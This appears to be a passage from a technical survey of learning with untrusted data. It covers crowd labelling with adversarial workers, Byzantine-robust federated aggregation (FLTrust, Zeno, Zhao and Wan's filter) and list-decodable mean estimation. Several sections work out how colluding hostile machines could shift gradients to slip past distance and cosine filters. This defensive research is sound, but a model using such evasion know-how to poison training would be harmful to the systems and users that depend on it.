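That constant can be very large. At α = 0.2, by Hoeffding's inequality, the learner needs about 11,400 workers per message to measure the crowd's agreement accurately enough on 6,000 messages, with a 1% chance of failure. The paper's labelling routine uses a constant 64 times smaller, which is too small for the paper's proof. Once 70% of the crowd is honest, 179 workers per message are enough, or about 1.1 million labels for 6,000 messages.

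In the trusted-only baseline, the expert labels all 46,000 messages. Using the crowd reduces that to 40, but the three training sets need over 3 million crowd labels, not counting restarts. So the method makes sense only when an expert label costs far more than a crowd label.

### Replacing labels with comparisons

Some questions are easier to answer as comparisons. In Zeng and Shen's example, it may take a specialist to decide whether a patient needs intensive care, but a medical resident can often say which of two patients is sicker. For the spam filter, the comparison would be which of two messages is more likely to be spam.

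With enough comparisons, the learner can sort 6,000 messages from least to most spam-like. It then needs labels only to find the point in the order where spam begins. It has the crowd label the middle message, which settles the labels for one half of the list, and repeats the process on the other half. The crowd has to label only 13 messages this way. With a 70% honest crowd and 97 workers per message, that is about 1,300 labels instead of 1.1 million.

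But sorting takes up to about 70,000 comparisons, and 212 workers make each one, so the crowd must answer up to about 15 million questions. In this example, comparisons save money only if each costs less than about a fourteenth as much as a label. Zeng and Shen acknowledge that they aim to replace labels, not to reduce the total number of questions. Earlier work had shown that, in general, any method needs on the order of d + 1/ε questions in total.

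The learner can also use comparisons to find h₁'s mistakes. It takes the most spam-like legitimate message and the least spam-like spam message from a small labelled sample. Any message ranked below the first is legitimate and any ranked above the second is spam, so only the few messages in between need further work.

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons* (Zeng and Shen, 2022) had already used this approach for crowds with an honest majority. When most workers are adversaries, votes on comparisons can also split, and again the filter queries too few workers to detect this. The 2023 algorithm therefore adds a test in which many workers compare each of the two reference messages with at least a few hundred random ones. If a vote splits, the expert answers that comparison and the learner drops the workers who got it wrong.

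Let β be the honest fraction of the workers who answer comparisons, and let T_α and T_β be the values of T for the two groups. Theorem 11 requires η to be below both α/16 and β/16. The table shows roughly how each count grows, omitting constants, smaller logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ.

| Questions | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answers | T_α | T_α + T_β |
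| Crowd labels | dT_α/(εα²) | (T_α + T_β) log(d/ε)/α² |
| Crowd comparisons | none | d(T_α + T_β)/(εβ²) |

The assumption about honest workers is harder to satisfy for comparisons than for labels. Honest workers must err with probability at most η on every pair, even when the two messages are almost equally spam-like. The learner cannot avoid such pairs, because sorting a list always involves comparing items that are adjacent in the final order.

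### Chosen and random verification

Zeng and Shen's learner needs so few verified points because it chooses which points to have verified, whereas in the model of Charikar and colleagues they are a random sample.

Suppose the adversaries lie about 2% of messages and answer honestly otherwise. Verifying a randomly chosen message would expose them only one time in fifty, so 40 useful tests would take about 2,000 expert labels. If they lied about a fraction slightly above ε, random verification would need on the order of T/ε labels. A learner that can choose which messages to verify needs only O(T), because it can pick those on which the crowd disagrees.

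Choosing which messages to verify has disadvantages too. The expert has to be available during training, and an existing archive of verified messages helps only if some of them split the crowd. The chosen messages are also unrepresentative, so the learner would need a separate random sample to estimate the filter's error rate or to select from a candidate list in the usual way.

The method also depends on workers not recognising the tests. The proof treats each worker as a fixed rule for answering, so a worker's answer to a message does not depend on whether the message is a test. If the spammers shared the test messages and answered only those correctly, the learner would drop no spammers and would restart with the same crowd. This attack would be easy in practice, since every new worker gets the same tests.

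### Why the distribution of messages does not matter

In mean estimation, the clean points have to cluster because the adversary can add whole data points. In the crowd model, the learner draws the messages and the adversaries control only labels. The learner can also get labels for the same message from any number of new workers. Combining these labels with the expert's answers lets it recover the true labels of its training messages. It can then use any standard method for learning from correct labels, and such methods work for every distribution.

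The learner couldn't do this with only one label per message. Zeng and Shen cite results showing that learning even linear classifiers under either Massart or adversarial noise is computationally hard without assumptions about the distribution.

Their guarantee instead assumes that some rule in the class labels every message correctly and that honest workers don't make consistent mistakes. Awasthi and colleagues also considered workers who are each permanently wrong about a small fraction ε of examples, and found that learning an accurate classifier then becomes a notoriously hard problem. They could still identify the good workers if these were a majority and every bad worker had an error rate of at least 4ε. Any two good workers then disagree on at most 2ε of examples, while a good worker and a bad one disagree on at least 3ε.

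There seems to be no direct follow-up from 2024 to 2026. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) solves a related problem without a crowd. The learner has only positive examples, such as confirmed spam, and several unlabelled datasets, one of which resembles the mail of interest. It can learn an accurate classifier in polynomial time without knowing which dataset that is. The result depends on the data distribution, since at least one dataset must be close enough to the mail of interest.

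## Combining gradients from mostly malicious machines

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word has to learn from what people type, but many people don't want to send their messages to a company. *Federated learning* trains a model while the data stay on the devices. A server holds the model's d parameters, w, and repeats three steps:

1. It sends w to n machines.
2. Each machine computes the gradient of the average loss on its own examples and sends it back.
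3. The server combines the gradients into one and moves w a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss.

*Distributed learning* is the broader term, which also covers a company that divides one dataset among its own computers.

The server can't see the data, so it can't check whether a gradient is genuine. An attacker may have taken over some of the phones or registered thousands of fake ones, and faulty hardware can also send nonsense. Computer scientists call a machine *Byzantine* if it may send anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

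If the honest machines' examples all come from the distribution of interest, each honest gradient is the true gradient plus random noise. In every round, the server has to estimate a mean in d dimensions from n vectors, of which only αn are honest. In the semi-verified version, the server also has k clean examples. If the gradient of a single example has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the server's average gradient over its clean examples has an error of up to about σ√(d/k), and the gradient from an honest machine with s examples has an error of up to about σ√(d/s).

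### Why averages and medians fail

One hostile machine can shift the average gradient by any amount, and the median fails once most machines are hostile. If a parameter's true gradient is 2 but 600 of 1,000 machines send −10, the median is −10 and the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

*Krum*, another popular rule, picks the gradient that is closest to its nearest neighbours. If most machines are hostile and all send the same vector, the distances between their gradients are zero and Krum picks that vector. All such rules compare the machines' gradients only with each other, so a hostile majority can always appear honest.

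### Comparing each gradient with the server's own

A server with some clean data can compare each gradient with its own. In 2019, Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, proposed to filter by distance. The server accepts a machine's gradient g if

‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ξ‖g₀‖,

where g₀ is the server's own gradient and ξ is a constant. It then averages g₀ with all the gradients it accepted. A small ξ keeps out more attacks but also more honest gradients. If the server knows an upper limit on the number of hostile machines, it can also keep only the closest gradients.

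Cao and Lai tested this method on a regression problem with 20 parameters, 100 machines and 1,000 clean examples. Ninety of the machines computed their gradients correctly and then sent the negative. The method still did better than training on the clean examples alone, so it had gained something from the ten honest machines. The proof does not guarantee this improvement when the server knows nothing about the number of hostile machines. The error bound is then no tighter than the one for ignoring all the machines, because in the worst case every machine is hostile and some of their gradients pass the test.

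*Zeno* (2018) had used clean data differently. The server estimates how much a small step along each gradient would reduce the loss on a sample of clean examples, then subtracts a penalty for the gradient's length to get a *descent score*. It averages the gradients with the highest scores, but has to decide in advance how many to keep. In one of Cao and Lai's tests, where 20 of 50 machines were honest, Zeno did worse than distance filtering when it kept only five gradients and about as well when it kept 20.

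Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, weight the gradients instead of accepting or rejecting them. They call the server's clean examples the *root dataset*, a name that later papers on federated learning have kept. In each round of FLTrust, the server does the following:

1. It trains briefly on the root dataset to get its own update, just as each machine does with its own data.
2. It gives each machine's update a *trust score*, which is the cosine of the angle between that update and the server's. If the angle is more than 90°, the score is zero.
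3. It rescales every update to the length of the server's.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the server's update points due east and has length 1. An honest update of length 2 points north-east, so its score is 0.71. A hostile update of length 1,000 points west and scores zero. Another hostile update of length 1,000 points almost due south, 80° from the server's, and scores 0.17. After rescaling, the weighted average points about 32° north of east. The second attacker affects the result, but far less than it would affect a plain average.

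The server leaves its own update out of the average. The update's trust score would be 1 even though it is computed from so few examples, so it might outweigh better updates from honest machines.

Cao and colleagues suggest a root dataset of about 100 examples, which a company can collect by hand. They note that Google had its own employees type on its phone keyboard for this purpose. They tested FLTrust on five image datasets and one of human activity recorded by smartphones. On one version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FLTrust's error rate was 4% under every attack they tried, while an attack designed against Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

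They also designed an attack against FLTrust. The attacker knows everything, including the server's update, and searches for the hostile updates that push the model furthest in the wrong direction. With 60% of the machines hostile and colluding, the error rate on the same digits was still 4%, which matches plain averaging with no attack. These are good results, but some of Cao and Lai's tests were much harsher, with 90% of the machines hostile.

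### Why the error still grows with the dimension

Zhao and Wan (2023) point out in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* that the known error bounds for distance filtering and Zeno are of order √(d/k), the same as for the clean data alone. For Zeno, they trace this to one term in the convergence theorem of a later version, Zeno++. FLTrust's own theorem covers any number of hostile machines, but its bound also grows like √(d/k).

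An attack on distance filtering shows that this is more than a weakness of the proofs. Suppose d = 10,000, the server has 100 clean examples, and each machine also has 100 examples. The server's gradient and each honest gradient are then about 10σ from the true gradient. Their errors are independent, so an honest gradient is typically about 14σ from the server's, and the server has to accept gradients at that distance.

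The hostile machines can estimate the true gradient from their own data, then all send it shifted by 10σ in the same direction. The server's error is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the hostile gradients are also about 14σ from the server's and pass the test as honest ones do. But the honest errors point in different directions and cancel in the average, while the shifts add up. If 90% of the machines are hostile, the average is 9σ from the truth, hardly better than the server's own 10σ. With 100,000 machines, averaging only the 10,000 honest gradients would have given an error of 0.1σ.

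Scores based on direction have the same problem. If the true gradient has length 5σ, noise of length 10σ leaves the server's gradient and each honest one about 63° from the true gradient. If the hostile machines all send gradients tilted 63° from the true one in the same direction, each gets about the same trust score as an honest machine. When 90% of the machines are hostile, FLTrust's weighted average is then about 61° from the true gradient.

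In both cases, the server reduces its comparison with each machine to a single number, which mixes the noise from all 10,000 directions and hides a shift in just one. The server could easily detect the shift if it measured along the right direction, because an honest gradient varies by only 0.1σ in any one direction.

### Clean data in a few directions, untrusted data in the rest

Zhao and Wan's estimator looks for those lines. It can estimate the mean of any high-dimensional data, so it applies to the general semi-verified problem as well as to gradients. The learner has n untrusted points and k trusted ones and chooses two settings, a number of directions p and a variance threshold λ. It then filters the untrusted points:

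1. Compute the average and covariance of the points that remain, and find the p perpendicular directions in which they vary most.
2. If the variance in the p-th of these directions is below λ, stop.
3. Otherwise, give each point a score. In each of the p directions, measure how many standard deviations the point is from the average, then square these numbers and add them up.
4. Remove each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

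When the filter stops, fewer than p directions have a variance of λ or more. The estimate is

μ̂ = P·(trusted average) + (I − P)·(average of the remaining untrusted points),

where the matrix P projects onto the p widest directions. In those directions the learner relies only on its trusted points, and in all other directions only on the untrusted ones. Zhao and Wan partly based the filter on a list-decoding algorithm from 2021.

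This method easily handles the attack with the agreed direction. The gradients vary by about 3σ along the agreed line and by at most 0.1σ along any other, so that line is among the p directions in which they vary most, and the server's clean gradient replaces the average along it. With α = 0.1, the theory requires p to be at least 81. The clean gradient's error over 81 directions is σ√(81/100), or 0.9σ, so the total error is about 0.9σ, compared with 9σ for distance filtering.

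### Why the filter keeps enough good points

The proof shows that the filter removes bad points faster than clean ones, even though the clean points are a minority. By construction, the average score of all the remaining points is exactly p, because each of the p directions contributes an average of 1.

Clean points score lower. As in the work of Charikar and colleagues, at least half of the clean points form a core whose variance around the true mean is at most about 8σ² in every direction when n is large. The filter runs only while all p directions have a variance of at least λ, which is more than 32σ², so the core's scatter contributes at most p/4 to its average score. The gap between the core's mean and the overall mean adds at most 2/α, which is less than p/4 because p is above 8/α. The core's average score is therefore at most p/2.

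So each round removes at most about half as large a fraction of the core as it does of all the points. At α = 0.1, the core starts as 5% of the data, and the proof shows that it always makes up at least 5% of the remaining points.

The remaining data may still be mostly bad, but outside the p widest directions the bad points can shift the average only a limited amount. Suppose the core's average is a distance D from the overall average along one of the narrower directions. Since the core is at least a twentieth of the data, the variance along that direction is at least D²/20. That variance is below 32σ², so D is at most about 25σ. The errors do not add up across thousands of directions, because the argument applies directly to the line joining the two averages.

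### The error bounds in numbers

Theorem 1 covers additive contamination. It assumes only that the covariance is at most σ² in every direction and that the adversary does not know the trusted points. If

p > 8/α and λ > 32σ²(1 + 2d/(αn)),

the expected squared error is at most

3σ²p/k + 15λ/(2α),

plus a term that vanishes quickly as n grows. With n well above d/α and p close to its minimum, the error is of order σ/√α, even for k = 1.

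The constants are large. For α = 0.1, the smallest allowed p is 81, and λ is about 32σ² when untrusted data are plentiful. With one trusted point, the bound on the squared error is 243σ² + 2,400σ², so the error is at most about 51σ. More trusted points barely lower the bound, because they reduce only the first term. With unlimited trusted data, the bound is still about 49σ, although the trusted average alone would have no error.

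Using 14 verified pictures alone gives a larger error than this only above about 34,000 dimensions. This threshold improves on the 180,000 dimensions for the explicit bound of Charikar and colleagues, but it is still too high for the camera example, which has 10,000 pixels.

The theorem has another limitation in that example. To simplify the proof, the algorithm first discards every point more than n^(1/3) from the origin. With a million pictures and σ = 1, this limit is 100, while the clean pictures are about 1,000 from the origin, so the algorithm would discard them all. Zhao and Wan say this step is unnecessary in practice, but their proof uses it, so the guarantee applies only if n is much larger or the origin is already close to the mean.

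Theorem 2 covers strong contamination, where the adversary chooses which clean points survive. The error bound has the same form, but λ must now be above

(8σ²/α)·(1 + √(16d(ln n)²/(3αn)))².

This makes the error of order σ/α instead of σ/√α and requires far more untrusted data. For the camera, with a million pictures, the error bound is about 860σ, whereas a single verified picture gives an error of about 100σ.

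Theorem 3 gives lower bounds that hold for every method. If

k ≤ ln(d/4) / (2α(ln(2/α) + 1)),

then with probability close to one half or more, the worst-case error is at least σ/√(2α) under additive contamination and σ/(√2·α) under strong contamination. These have the same dependence on α as the upper bounds, so Zhao and Wan conclude that their method is optimal up to constants. The table gives the values for α = 0.1 with plentiful untrusted data.

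| Bound on the error | Additive contamination | Strong contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Wan's estimator, one trusted point | 51σ | 79σ |
| Zhao and Wan's estimator, unlimited trusted points | 49σ | 77σ |
| No method can guarantee less than | 2.2σ | 7.1σ |

In a million dimensions, the theorem's condition on k holds for up to 15 trusted points, so no method with 15 or fewer can guarantee an error below about 2.2σ.

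The proof does not seem to support this number, apparently because it underestimates how much each trusted point reveals. It uses the hard example of Diakonikolas and colleagues, which a few trusted points are enough to solve because only the right coordinate is likely to be positive in all of them. In Zhao and Wan's version, each of the other coordinates is positive in 5% of clean points. With 15 trusted points, the chance that any of the million wrong coordinates is positive in all of them is about 3 in 10¹⁴. With four trusted points, about six wrong coordinates would still fit, so the example establishes the bound for k up to 4. For larger k, it does not rule out a better method.

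### Comparison with choosing from a list

Zhao and Wan argue that their direct method needs only one trusted point to reach an error of order σ/√α, while choosing from a list of about 1/α candidates takes on the order of log(1/α) trusted points to reach an error of the same order.

The difference is probably smaller than this suggests. The number of trusted points needed to choose a candidate depends on how much extra error is acceptable, and here the list is already inaccurate. For 20 candidates and Gaussian data, choosing the candidate nearest to a single trusted point adds at most about 7.3σ to the error of the best one, with 95% probability. If we assume only bounded variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a weaker limit of about 39σ. Both limits grow no faster than 1/√α as the list gets longer, so one trusted point can be enough for either approach.

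The direct method has a clearer advantage when the learner does not know α. List-decoding algorithms need α as an input, and a learner who underestimates it to be safe gets a less accurate list. In Zhao and Wan's method, p can range from about 1/α to about k/α without changing the order of the error. Suppose the true α is 0.1, but the learner fears it may be 0.01 and sets p to 801 instead of 81. With 50 trusted points and plentiful untrusted data, the error bound rises only from 49.0σ to 49.5σ. The learner must still know σ to set the threshold, and under strong contamination the threshold also depends directly on α.

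### From one gradient to a trained model

Using the estimator in every round of training gives Theorem 4. If the loss is strongly convex, the gradients have light tails and there are at least about d/α machines, the final parameters have an error of order

(σ/√α)·(1/√k + 1/√s)

up to logarithmic factors. Under strong contamination, 1/√s becomes 1/√(αs). The number of clean examples has to grow only logarithmically with the number of machines and rounds. For 500 machines, 1,000 rounds and a 5% failure probability, the theorem requires 33.

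The error does not grow with the number of parameters d, but the number of machines required does. At α = 0.1, a model with a million parameters needs about ten million machines. Zhao and Wan acknowledge that they have no good bound when parameters far outnumber machines, as they usually do in neural networks.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It bounds the error of the clean gradient for a fixed w, but after the first round w depends on the same clean examples that the server reuses. Cao and Lai allowed for this by proving a bound that holds for all w at once, but that bound contains √d. A server could avoid the problem by using fresh clean examples in every round, but it would have to verify many more of them. Reusing the examples also weakens the secrecy assumption, since hostile machines receive the new w each round and can infer something about the clean gradient from how w changed.

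### Experiments with 50 clean examples

Zhao and Wan compared four ways to combine gradients: their own estimator, distance filtering, Zeno, and the server's clean data alone. They divided 50,000 examples of a linear regression problem among 500 machines and gave the server 50 clean examples. Of the machines, 350 were hostile and sent random noise centred at zero.

With 25 parameters, their method converged about as well as distance filtering and Zeno. With 50, it was clearly better, and with 100 or more, only theirs still converged properly. When only 150 machines were hostile, all three methods worked, but theirs was still the best.

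The attack is simple and happens to work especially well against distance filtering in high dimensions. If training starts with all parameters at zero, the noise in honest gradients grows quickly with the dimension because each machine has only 100 examples. The hostile vectors are much shorter. With 25 parameters, the typical distance from the server's gradient is about 6 for an honest gradient and 9 for a hostile one, so the filter keeps the honest ones. With 200 parameters, the distances are about 49 and 45, so the filter tends to keep the hostile ones.

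A plain average might have done well here because the hostile vectors nearly cancel one another. The average of all 500 gradients points in roughly the right direction, at 30% of the proper length. Zhao and Wan left out methods that do not use clean data because they considered the comparison unfair. Their experiment therefore shows that their method is better than the older filters against this attack, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform against a competent attacker.

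They also trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units on MNIST. With 350 hostile machines, distance filtering made no progress in the first ten rounds and stayed well behind. Zeno did much better, perhaps because its score is higher for gradients that point the same way as the server's, and Zhao and Wan's method did best. They note that earlier papers used much larger clean datasets, which explains why the older methods did worse here than in their original tests.

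Theorem 1 cannot explain this success. The network has about 25,000 parameters, far more than the number of machines. For one round, the theorem bounds the error at about 48σ, while using the 50 clean images alone gives an error of at most about 23σ.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, the later conference version of Zhao and Wan's paper. They made 400 of the 500 machines hostile and added a sign-flip attack, in which each hostile machine sends the negative of its true gradient, so a plain average points the wrong way. The new method did about as well as the older ones with 20 parameters, better with 50 and better still with 100. It also did best on MNIST in nearly all cases, most clearly when 80% of the machines were hostile.

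The sign-flip attack, however, suits the method well. It splits the gradients into two clusters on a single line through zero, so they spread very widely in one direction, and the server needs clean data mainly in that direction. An attacker who knew the method would spread the damage over as many directions as possible. Liu and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also set p to 5 when 80% of the machines were hostile, but their theorem requires p above 40, so the experiments do not test the version of the method it covers.

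### Recent methods for hostile majorities

Several groups have since developed other ways to use the server's data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) groups the machines by their models' loss on the server's trusted data. The method needs only one honest machine besides the server, and it doesn't need the number of hostile machines as an input. On three image datasets, it clearly outperformed averages, medians and Krum against flipped labels, flipped signs and random noise. Those methods use no trusted data, so the comparison doesn't show whether grouping by loss is better than FLTrust or Zhao and Wan's estimator.

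Many newer methods keep FLTrust's basic design. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also trains on a root dataset in each round and uses the resulting update as the reference direction for all the machines. Its requirements for the root dataset are no stricter than FLTrust's.

Another line of work deals with honest machines whose data differ, as when people type in different languages. The proofs of Cao and Lai, FLTrust, and Zhao and Wan all assume that every honest machine draws from the same distribution. Without that assumption, an honest gradient can look hostile merely because it comes from unusual data. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) combines training on a small server dataset, filtering, and the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to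 all the gradients. The geometric median alone works only when fewer than half the machines are hostile, so when most are hostile, the filter must first remove enough of them. *FedGuard* (2025) is designed for systems where a very high share of machines are hostile and local data differ greatly. It detects hostile models by their biases, using techniques adapted from *membership inference*, which is normally used to test whether a particular example was in a model's training data.

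*FL-OA* (2026) argues that servers often have no clean root dataset, which limits the use of methods like FLTrust in practice. In an earlier system, FL-Auditor, a third party holds the root dataset and checks the machines' updates jointly with the server. *FL-OA* builds on this outside auditing and also tries to allow for root data that differ from the data on the devices.

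## How many trusted and untrusted examples are needed

The direct estimator and selection from a short list both need very few trusted points, but adding more barely reduces their error. Two papers from 2025 help to show how much trusted and untrusted data are needed for a smaller error. Unless stated otherwise, the clean data below are Gaussian with σ = 1 and independent noise in every coordinate.

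### Longer lists with smaller errors

For lists of about 1/α candidates, the best possible error is of order √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues asked how much longer the list must be to reach an arbitrary error ε. Until then, nobody knew whether this was possible at all without letting the length grow with the dimension. They proved that a list of length

L = exp(C·log²(1/α)/ε²)

is enough, where C is a constant, and that every such list must be about this long, though with a smaller constant in the exponent. The dimension d does not appear.

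For the proof, suppose the untrusted data are so plentiful that the learner knows their density D(x) at every point x. If the true mean is μ, then a fraction α of the data comes from a Gaussian centered at μ, so D(x) is everywhere at least α times the density of that Gaussian. Any mean for which this bound holds is called *α-consistent*. The learner builds its list by adding α-consistent means, each more than ε from all those already on the list, until no more can be added. The true mean is α-consistent, so it must be within ε of some mean on the list.

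We can limit the length of the list by dividing space into one region per candidate, where region i contains the points at which candidate i's cloud is denser than all the others. If q_i is the share of candidate i's cloud that lies in region i, then region i contains at least a fraction αq_i of the data, because the candidate is consistent. The regions don't overlap, so these fractions add up to at most one, and the sum of all the q_i is at most 1/α.

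If the candidates are far apart, each q_i is at least one half, so there can be at most 2/α candidates, or eight when α = 0.25. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had already used essentially this argument for short lists.

The clouds of candidates only 0.1 apart overlap almost completely, and each q_i can be very small. If the clouds were identical, the q_i would add up to 1 no matter how long the list was, and there would be no contradiction. The proof has to show that the sum exceeds 1/α, which is 4 in this example, when the list is long enough.

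Chen and colleagues do this by comparing q_i with p_i, the probability that candidate i is the one farthest along the direction of a random Gaussian vector. Exactly one candidate is farthest, so the p_i add up to one. The vectors for which candidate i is farthest form a set with probability p_i, and q_i is at least the probability of that set after widening it by ε/2 on every side.

Among sets of a given probability, widening adds the least to a set that consists of everything beyond a flat boundary. If the set has probability one in a million, that boundary is 4.75 from the centre, and moving it inwards by 0.05 raises the probability by 28%. With a million candidates and equal p_i, the q_i therefore add up to at least 1.28. A longer list makes each set less probable and moves the boundary further out, so the same widening raises the probability by a larger percentage. The sum grows roughly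 like exp(cε√log L) for some constant c, and it passes 1/α once log L is a large enough multiple of log²(1/α)/ε².

The p_i need not be equal, however. If they were ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the sum would stay bounded however long the list was. The separation between candidates rules this out. By Sudakov's inequality, the winner among many well-separated candidates lies far out on average, which could not happen if the same few candidates nearly always won. Applying this argument directly gives a much longer list, with log L of order log⁴(1/α)/ε⁶. To reach the stated length, the proof covers the candidates with balls and repeatedly halves the radius, bounding the list's growth at each step.

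### Why the list has to be long

The proof that long lists are necessary uses an adversary who makes many candidate means consistent with the same data. For example, with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, half the data form a standard Gaussian cloud around the origin, and each candidate mean is 0.2 from the origin along a different coordinate axis. For a candidate to be consistent, the data must contain a cloud around it with a quarter of the total weight.

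The central cloud already supplies nearly all of those points. It has too few only where the relevant coordinate is above about 3.57, and the adversary can fill that gap with about five points per million. The other half of the data is therefore enough for roughly 100,000 candidates, if there are that many dimensions. Any two candidates are 0.28 apart, so no list entry can be within 0.1 of both, and the list needs at least 100,000 entries.

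The formula for L with C = 1 gives about 10⁸³ entries for the same α and ε. The true minimum could be anywhere in this range, or above it, since C may be larger than 1. Because C is in an exponent, ignoring it can change the estimate greatly.

### The price in trusted points

Once the learner has the list, it can choose a candidate by tournament. Corollary 1.5 of Chen and colleagues states that this takes on the order of

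(log L)/ε²

trusted points, which is proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴. Averaging trusted points alone takes d/ε² of them to reach the same error. The list therefore saves trusted data only when d is larger than log L.

For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, log L is (1.39)²/0.01, or about 190. Selection then needs about 19,000 trusted points, while averaging needs 100 per dimension. In 50 dimensions, averaging needs 5,000, so the untrusted data don't help. In 10,000 dimensions, averaging needs a million, so selecting from the list takes about 98% fewer trusted points. The table shows the same comparison for other errors, with α = 0.25, d = 10,000 and all constants set to 1.

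| Target error ε | log L | Trusted points with the list | Trusted points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 31 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 1,200 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 190 | 19,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 19,000 | 190 million | 100 million |

Halving the target error multiplies the number of examples needed by 16 with the list and by 4 with averaging. In any dimension, averaging therefore needs fewer examples once the target error is small enough, which here means below about 0.014.

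Choosing the candidate nearest to the trusted average gives an error of at most ε + 2τ, where τ is the accuracy of the projections, and takes about 2(log L)/τ² trusted points. Under this bound, guaranteeing a total error of 0.1 takes the fewest trusted points when the list has error ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.025. Even with C = 1, that is about 2.5 million points. Accounting for the constants therefore raises the break-even dimension from 190 to about 25,000, so this calculation does not show any reduction in trusted data for the camera, which has 10,000 pixels.

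The result also depends on knowing the covariance exactly. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise in each direction, the lower bound of Charikar and colleagues applies, and the number of trusted points has to grow with the dimension to get the error below a certain level.

### The price in untrusted points

The corollary needs at least d^(O(log L)) + exp(L) untrusted points. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1, L is about 10⁸³, so exp(L) is a number with about 10⁸³ digits, far larger than the size of any possible dataset.

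A one-dimensional example suggests why fine distinctions take so much data. Suppose the untrusted data form a single standard Gaussian cloud around zero, and the learner wants to know whether a quarter of them could be clean points with mean 0.1. They could not, but the evidence is very far out. Only beyond about 13.9 would the quarter-weight cloud be denser than the data, and about 3 points in 10⁴⁴ lie there. With any realistic sample, the learner has to treat 0.1 as a possible mean. (This does not prove that an accurate list needs that much data. In one dimension, the learner could simply list closely spaced values.)

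The algorithm avoids measuring the density directly. It first runs an earlier method to get O(1/α) rough candidates, each within about √log(1/α) of a possible answer, and works around each one in turn:

1. It filters the data using *Hermite polynomials*, a family of polynomials whose averages over a Gaussian cloud are simple functions of its mean. The filter removes almost no clean points.
2. From the averages of these polynomials over the remaining data, it finds a subspace that contains the true mean up to a small error.
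3. It tries every point on a fine grid in that subspace. It keeps a point if some weighting of the data, with total weight αn, has nearly the same moments around it as a standard Gaussian.
4. It discards any candidate that is too close to one already on the list.

The regions argument limits the length of the final list, but it has to be adapted because the learner has checked only moments, not densities. Chen and colleagues prove that if enough moments match, the share of points in each region is also about right.

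For fixed α and ε, the running time is polynomial in d, which is why they describe an error of 0.01 as achievable in "fully-polynomial time". But the exponent is of order log L, which is about 190 in the example even with constants set to 1. The dimension of the subspace in step 2 doesn't depend on d, but its formula gives a number with about 80,000 digits, so for any real dataset the subspace could be the whole space. The theorem shows that accurate lists are possible in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm at this accuracy.

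### Several sources with different corruption rates

So far the learner has had one untrusted dataset with a single clean fraction. But medical data, for example, often come from several hospitals, some more careful than others. Chaudhuri and colleagues let each point i have its own known probability λ_i of being corrupt, and ask which points are worth using. Rough estimates of these probabilities are enough for the upper bounds, provided they don't underestimate the true values by more than a constant factor.

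Their answer depends on the function

f(λ, s) = min over t of [s/N(t) + t²],

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most t. For data known only to lie inside a ball of radius r, the smallest possible worst-case squared error is r²·f(λ, 1), up to a constant factor. A learner can reach it by choosing the best threshold t, averaging all the points at or below it and discarding the rest.

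The two terms correspond to the two sources of error in the average. An average of N(t) points has a squared sampling error of at most about r²/N(t). If a fraction t of the points is corrupt, those points can shift the average by up to 2rt, which contributes a multiple of r²t² to the squared error. A higher threshold lowers the first term and raises the second.

Suppose a doctor has checked 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, scored as +1 and −1, and wants to know the average score in the whole population. Here r = 1. The trusted diagnoses alone give f = 1/100 = 0.01, or an error of about 0.1.

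If a huge archive has a corruption rate of 90%, including it makes the second term 0.81, so the doctor should discard it. If the rate is 5%, the second term is 0.0025, and the error falls to about 0.05. At that rate, only 34 records are enough to bring f below 0.01. For an unlimited archive, including or discarding it gives the same f when t² = 1/100, at a corruption rate of 10%.

In general, the break-even rate for k trusted points is 1/√k. With 10,000 trusted diagnoses, it would be 1%, so a learner with more trusted data should be more selective about the untrusted data.

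The value of a source also depends on what other data are available. Suppose the doctor has the 100 trusted diagnoses, 1,000 from a good hospital with a corruption rate of 2%, and 100,000 from a worse one with a rate of 8%. Using everything gives f ≈ 0.0064, which is better than using the trusted data alone. But using only the trusted data and the good hospital's records gives f ≈ 0.0013, so the doctor should discard the worse hospital's 100,000 records.

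The break-even rate is approximate because the theorem ignores constant factors. A smoother rule gives each point a weight that falls linearly with its corruption rate until the weight reaches zero. With 100 trusted points and an unlimited archive, this rule gives the archive 57% of the total weight at a corruption rate of 5%, 25% at a rate of 10%, and 0.4% at a rate of 90%. In small tests on synthetic data, Chaudhuri and colleagues found that both rules beat methods that assume a single corruption rate, and that the weighted rule sometimes beat the threshold rule.

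No other method can extract much more information from the bad archive. Suppose the true share of yes answers is either 45% or 55%. If it is 45%, an adversary who controls 9.1% of the archive can change no answers to yes until the archive is split exactly in half. If it is 55%, the adversary can do the reverse. The archive then looks the same in both cases, however large it is. The doctor can tell the cases apart only by using the 100 trusted diagnoses, and the best test based on them is wrong about 16% of the time.

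### Why the dimension decides

When most points in an untrusted source are bad, Chen and colleagues still use it to replace most of the trusted data, while Chaudhuri and colleagues discard it. This apparent disagreement comes from how many points are needed to estimate the mean from trusted data alone.

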